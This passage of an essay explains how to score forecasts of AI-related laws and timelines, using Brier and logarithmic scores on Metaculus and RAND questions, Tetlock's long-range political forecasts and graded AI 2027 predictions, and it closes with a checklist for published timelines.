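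The two proper scores differ most when a forecaster nearly rules out an event that then happens. If an AI system became a legal person, forecasts of 1% and 0.01% would get similar Brier scores of 0.98 and 1.00. Their logarithmic scores would be 4.6 and 9.2, and a forecast of 0% would score infinity. The logarithmic score is therefore more useful for comparing forecasts of very unlikely events.

### A federal AI law before 2026

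The Metaculus question *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation* had a deadline of 1 January 2026. In January 2025, the pooled forecast from 25 forecasters was 65%. It had fallen to 5% by August, and in October it was 1%, from 162 forecasters.

Congress did pass one law that mentions AI in that time, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. It is the only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent. According to the law firm Mintz, it expressly covers images made with "machine learning, artificial intelligence", and it gives websites 48 hours to remove an image after a victim complains. Zweifel-Keegan and Bushey called it a "privacy, AI law" in *TAKE IT DOWN Act*.

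Whether such a law "regulates AI" depends on the criteria. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked a similar question with the same deadline, *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes*. A qualifying law had to name AI, create binding requirements, and regulate AI systems, models or their development. The TAKE IT DOWN Act arguably met the first two conditions. RAND noted in its background text that both chambers had passed the bill, but explained that the bill dealt with the publication of AI-generated content and did not directly regulate AI systems. RAND resolved its question as no.

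Metaculus' forecasters evidently read their question the same way, because they gave 1% in October, and the answer would have been known in May if the act had counted. The table shows the scores on that reading and the scores if the act counted.

| Date in 2025 | Forecast | Brier score if no | Logarithmic score if no | Brier score if the act counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | 65% | 0.4225 | 1.05 | 0.1225 |
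| August | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 0.9025 |
| October | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.9801 |

If the answer is no, the same crowd scored much worse than a coin toss in January and almost perfectly in October. Some of the improvement came simply from having less time left for a bill to pass. At a constant rate, a 65% chance over a full year falls to 23% with three months left. The crowd's forecast fell much lower than that, so forecasters had also learned that Congress was unlikely to act.

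The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2025) reports that its crowd forecast about 4% on 1 May and 1% by early June. A 4% forecast scores 0.0016, far better than Metaculus' 0.4225, but RAND's crowd made it four months after Metaculus' forecast. A fair comparison uses forecasts from the same day, or averages each crowd's score over the days when both questions were open. Someone who publishes a timeline late in the period has the same advantage as RAND's crowd, so a score means little without the date of the forecast.

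### Scoring a date that has not arrived

A forecast of a date is equivalent to a series of yes-or-no forecasts, one for each possible deadline. The simplest way to score the distribution is to add up the Brier scores for each deadline. As the deadlines get closer together, the sum becomes the continuous ranked probability score.

Suppose two forecasters predict on 1 January 2026 when a US state will first require companies to register AI agents. One has a median date of 1 January 2030 and the other of 1 January 2040, and both assume a constant rate. The last two columns give their scores if the first law takes effect in mid-2029.

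| Before 1 January | 2030 forecaster | 2040 forecaster | Brier score, 2030 forecaster | Brier score, 2040 forecaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 16% | 5% | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 2028 | 29% | 9% | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 2029 | 41% | 14% | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 2030 | 50% | 18% | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 2031 | 58% | 22% | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Total | | | 0.70 | 1.31 |

Suppose it is January 2028 and no state has acted. The question is censored, meaning we know only a lower limit on the date, so only the top two rows can be scored. The 2040 forecaster is ahead, but this is weak evidence. That forecaster gave a 91% chance of no law by 2028, and the other gave 71%. An observer who initially thought both were equally likely to be right should now favour the 2040 forecaster by only 56% to 44%.

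Two years without the event can't refute a median of 2030, because they test only the probability that a forecaster placed before 2028. A third forecaster might have put nearly all the probability between 2029 and 2031, which also gives a median of 2030, and would have lost almost nothing by January 2028.

Censored questions also favour late forecasts. A forecaster who says "never" gets a perfect score every year until the event happens. Under the logarithmic score, each year without the event adds the forecaster's own rate to their penalty, 0.17 for the 2030 forecaster and 0.05 for the 2040 forecaster. When the law arrives, each penalty rises by −ln of the rate, or 1.75 and 3.01 respectively. The 2040 forecaster therefore leads until the law arrives, but the 2030 forecaster would finish ahead if it arrived before early 2036.

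A forecaster whose median is 2030 still has to update in January 2028 if no law has passed by then. If the assumed rate stays the same, the median moves to January 2032 and the chance of a law before 2030 falls from 50% to 29%. A forecaster who assumed a constant rate and still gives 2030 as the median must have raised the rate, and should explain why.

### AI questions on Metaculus

Leaving censored questions (those still unresolved) out of a track record can reverse the bias it appears to show. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) describes a July 2021 review of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak evidence that forecasters expected progress too soon. Metaculus then had 41 AI questions that asked for a date, and only 7 had resolved. Those 7 were skewed towards early events, because an event that was going to come late could not have resolved its question yet.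 Six of them came earlier than forecast, which taken alone would suggest that forecasters expected progress too late. Across all 41 questions, however, forecasters had given 7 events at least a 50% chance of happening by the time of the review, and only 3 of them had happened.

The crowd also overestimated how many of the 41 developments in the yes-or-no questions would happen. Its forecasts implied that about 17 would, and 11 did. Most of these questions were about technical progress over less than a year, so they are weak evidence of how well the crowd predicts legal change.

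In a later review of its own record, Metaculus reported a Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no AI questions and rejected the criticism that this was "near chance". A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave every event either a 29% or a 71% chance would get about the same score, which is better than a coin toss, but not by much.

In 2021, up to 40 AI questions were overdue to be settled. The person who wrote them planned to settle them within weeks, but had not done so eighteen months later. If nobody is responsible for settling questions, the record will contain mainly the easy ones, and a question about whether an AI-run company "took part" in a lawsuit could wait for years.

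### Political forecasts over 25 years

Evidence on forecasts of ten years or more is scarce because a proper experiment takes that long. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, observes that people who write about the subject tend to pick a few old predictions that look brilliant or foolish, to suit their argument. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) is a rare exception. It scores forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead.

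Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Each group judged how likely 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, were to declare themselves nuclear powers after a test explosion. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and changes to national borders. Tetlock and colleagues counted participants as experts if they had worked or written on the topic professionally. The table gives average Brier scores. The base-rate columns show the score for predicting, in every case, the rate at which the events actually happened, which nobody could have known at the time.

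| Years ahead | Nuclear: experts | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: experts | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Nuclear experts beat both the other participants and the base rate at 10 and 25 years. Over 25 years, they assigned an average probability of 72% to events that happened and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the others. Expertise made no difference in forecasts about borders.

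The nuclear experts' advantage came mostly from distinguishing the cases that came true from those that didn't, rather than from better calibration. Over 25 years, 12% of cases came true, so someone who gave every candidate a 12% chance would have been perfectly calibrated, even while giving Pakistan and Sweden the same probability.

These results are encouraging, but Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing topics to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. Participants spent only about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of 10%, so 65% of their answers were zero. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers.

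Laws on AI agents resemble the nuclear questions in that specialists can see preparations, such as a draft statute, before the event. But Pakistan and North Korea already had weapons programmes under way, while hardly anyone has begun to prepare a law that would make an AI system itself a legal person. The study therefore supports specialists' forecasts about Delaware's bill more than it supports anyone's date for AI personhood.

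### Graded scenarios and yearly predictions

Several forecasters of AI progress have graded their own work, but few of their predictions concern law. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with events. It estimated that progress on its measures, none of which was a law or regulation, was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that the best model would score 85% on a software-repair test by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, slightly exceeded the prediction.

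*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an independent project, covers 53 of the scenario's predictions, including some about governance. In April 2026 it rated 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track, 4 as behind, and 22 as having no clear verdict. It found that predictions about safety, security and governance were coming true earlier than those about capabilities. That fits the rapid executive action of summer 2026, but the tracker's leading example was a model that found software vulnerabilities, not a law. "On track" is a judgement about a trend, since nobody can know yet whether a prediction for late 2027 will come true.

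State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. In an analysis of the predictions up to 2024, the six on policy included three hits, two partial hits and one miss, and the four on geopolitics included one hit, one partial hit and two misses. The misses were more often wrong about timing than direction. For example, the report predicted in 2018 that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year. That was a miss in 2019, but chips were central to American export controls by 2022.

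These predictions had no probabilities, so no one can compute a Brier score for them. Correctly predicting something that was 95% likely counts as much as correctly predicting something unlikely. One prediction also combined two events, that President Trump would issue an order to ban state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. According to State of AI Report's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* (2026), the order came in December 2025 but the part about the Court remains unresolved. Two separate predictions would have given one clear result within months.

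### Objections to scoring

A timeline for legal personhood may contain only one event, which is too few to show skill. Even with many events, small differences between forecasters take a long time to appear. Suppose events happen 30% of the time, and one forecaster always says 30% while another says 40%. The better forecaster's average advantage is only 0.01 per question, and it takes about 340 independent questions to reach twice its standard error. If the worse forecaster says 70% instead, about 21 questions are enough. Scoring can therefore expose large errors in a field with few events, but it can't rank two sensible forecasters.

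The last three sections gave nine probabilities of at least 5% for events before 2029, including 31% for a state accepting AI-managed companies and 10% for a state registration law. If all nine are right and the events are independent, their expected average Brier score is about 0.165, but chance could easily put it anywhere from 0.10 to 0.23. A score above 0.30 would be a good reason to distrust the estimates for later years.

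A single rare event can also reverse a ranking. In a study by Tetlock and colleagues, nuclear experts gave war with nuclear weapons a 5% chance within ten years, while the other participants gave it 13%. No such war occurred, so the experts scored better, but they would have scored worse if one had.

The events in a legal timeline are not independent, so the questions about them provide less information for scoring than their number suggests. A federal law overriding state AI laws could resolve dozens of questions about states to "no" on the same day. A set of *n* questions with an average pairwise correlation of *r* carries about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent questions, so fifty questions with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about five independent ones.

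The usual way to keep one topic from dominating a score is to group related questions and weight each group equally. The AI Futures Project did this because 7 of its 15 measurable predictions were about computing power. Progress was 75% of the predicted pace when it averaged the 15 predictions individually, and 58% to 66% when it averaged by category. Someone scoring a legal timeline should choose the groups before seeing the results.

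Disputed wording is easier to handle, because a scorer can calculate the result under each reading. Tetlock and colleagues did this for India, which exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but did not declare itself a nuclear power until 1998. Counting it as a declared power a decade earlier left the five-year scores of experts and non-experts unchanged. The reading matters more for the federal AI bill, where counting the TAKE IT DOWN Act changes the score of October's forecast from nearly perfect to nearly the worst possible. When the ranking depends on the reading, as it also could in the dispute over OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-5.6, the scorer should publish both results and not name a winner.

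The hardest objection to answer is that a forecast can change what it predicts. On 10 November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. The forecast assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown", but the same post urged companies to pause or slow down. If companies followed this advice and the AI arrived in 2030, an ordinary score would penalise the forecast even though its warning had worked.

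Stating the assumption lets a scorer set the forecast aside if a slowdown occurs, but it also gives the forecasters an excuse for a miss. Anthropic announced a training delay of at least six weeks on 30 November, and somebody would have to decide whether that was "substantial". Forecasters would do better to define the slowdown in advance and publish its probability, forecasts with and without it, and an overall forecast. Whether or not the slowdown occurs, a scorer can then grade its probability, the overall forecast and the conditional forecast that applies.

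Legal forecasts can change events in the same way. A legislature might ban AI personhood because of a widely reported prediction that it is coming. A confident prediction of mandatory registration might persuade companies to register their agents voluntarily, which would weaken the case for a law. The effect is probably small for most timelines, because few legislators read them.

### Tests before the final date

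Events due within a year or two can test the reasoning behind a much later date. The 31% chance of AI-managed companies before 2029 depends mostly on Delaware, where the forecaster put the chance of a legislator introducing the bill by mid-2028 at 85%. If nobody has introduced it by then, the chance of such companies before 2029 falls to a few per cent.

Other near-term questions already exist, but they are useful only if their answers would change the later forecast. Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* covers new safety requirements on private AI companies in 2026. It stood at 26% in May and closes at the end of December. The model reviews in the executive order of 2 June do not seem to count as such a requirement, because they are voluntary. State of AI Report predicts that within a year a US state will require businesses to accept cancellations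 and claims from consumers' AI agents. Such a law would be good evidence that legislators are willing to give agents a role in consumer transactions, but poor evidence about personhood.

Readers can check forecasts on related questions for consistency as soon as they are published. In October 2025, Metaculus' forecasters gave a 72% chance that a new US law would regulate powerful open-source AI more tightly than closed AI before 2028. They gave only a 25% chance that any federal law, regulation or executive order would mandate safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029. Both forecasts could be right, for example if the new law restricted exports of open models without requiring any checks. But an author who publishes both numbers should be able to describe a law that would fit them.

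The same check works for forecasts over different periods. At a constant rate, a 10% chance within 5 years implies 19% within 10 years and 41% within 25. Tetlock and colleagues found that most people raised their forecasts too little as the period lengthened, and that the nuclear experts came closest to the constant-rate formula. A forecaster who gives 10% within 5 years and 15% within 25 needs to explain why the rate would fall so sharply after the first 5 years.

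Revisions to a forecast offer another test, because nobody should be able to predict their direction. If a forecaster says 30% today but expects to say 40% next month, the forecast should already be 40%. Metaculus' *Will community prediction rise for AI safety checks* (2025) asked on 18 August whether the crowd's forecast on mandatory safety checks would rise by 29 August. Forecasters gave a rise a 30% chance, and the forecast did not rise. If such questions regularly had confident and correct answers, the crowd would be reacting too slowly to news.

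According to AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for human-level general AI moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2050, 2030, 2029 and then 2027 by December 2022. It then moved later several times, to December 2030. His forecasts for related milestones have since moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and updates in August and November shortened the timelines further.

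Long runs of revisions in one direction suggest that a forecaster reacts too little to news. The evidence here is weak because the earliest medians are rough reconstructions and the milestones vary. If a forecaster assumes a constant yearly chance of reaching a milestone, the median moves later as time passes without it, so the probability by a fixed date is a better measure for this test.

A large revision can also be a sign that a forecast was overconfident. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that better models and evidence had made them "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, they estimated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. One such surprise could be bad luck,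 and METR's estimate was very uncertain, but several in a row would show that the forecast ranges were too narrow.

### A checklist for a published timeline

If the event is too vague to settle, the later checks hardly matter.

| Check | What a good timeline has |
| --- | --- |
| Event | Criteria that a stranger could apply using a statute, court docket or public register |
| Near misses | The closest existing law, by name, and whether it counts |
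| Settlement | A named person or body that will decide the answer, and a date for doing so |
| Probabilities | Figures for at least three dates, plus the chance that the event never happens |
| Date of forecast | The day the author made it, with earlier versions still available |
| Past cases | A reference class that includes cases in which nothing happened |
| Drivers | A stated effect for each driver, without counting the same development twice |
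| Assumptions | The chance that each major assumption fails, and the forecast if it does |
| Consistency | Lower probabilities for harder events, and a reason for any sharp change in the yearly rate |
| Early tests | Several events due within two years that would change the later dates |
| Comparison | A simple rival forecast, such as the base rate or "no change", from the same day |
| Interests | A statement of what the author gains if readers believe the dates |
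| Record | The author's earlier forecasts, including the misses, preferably graded by somebody else |
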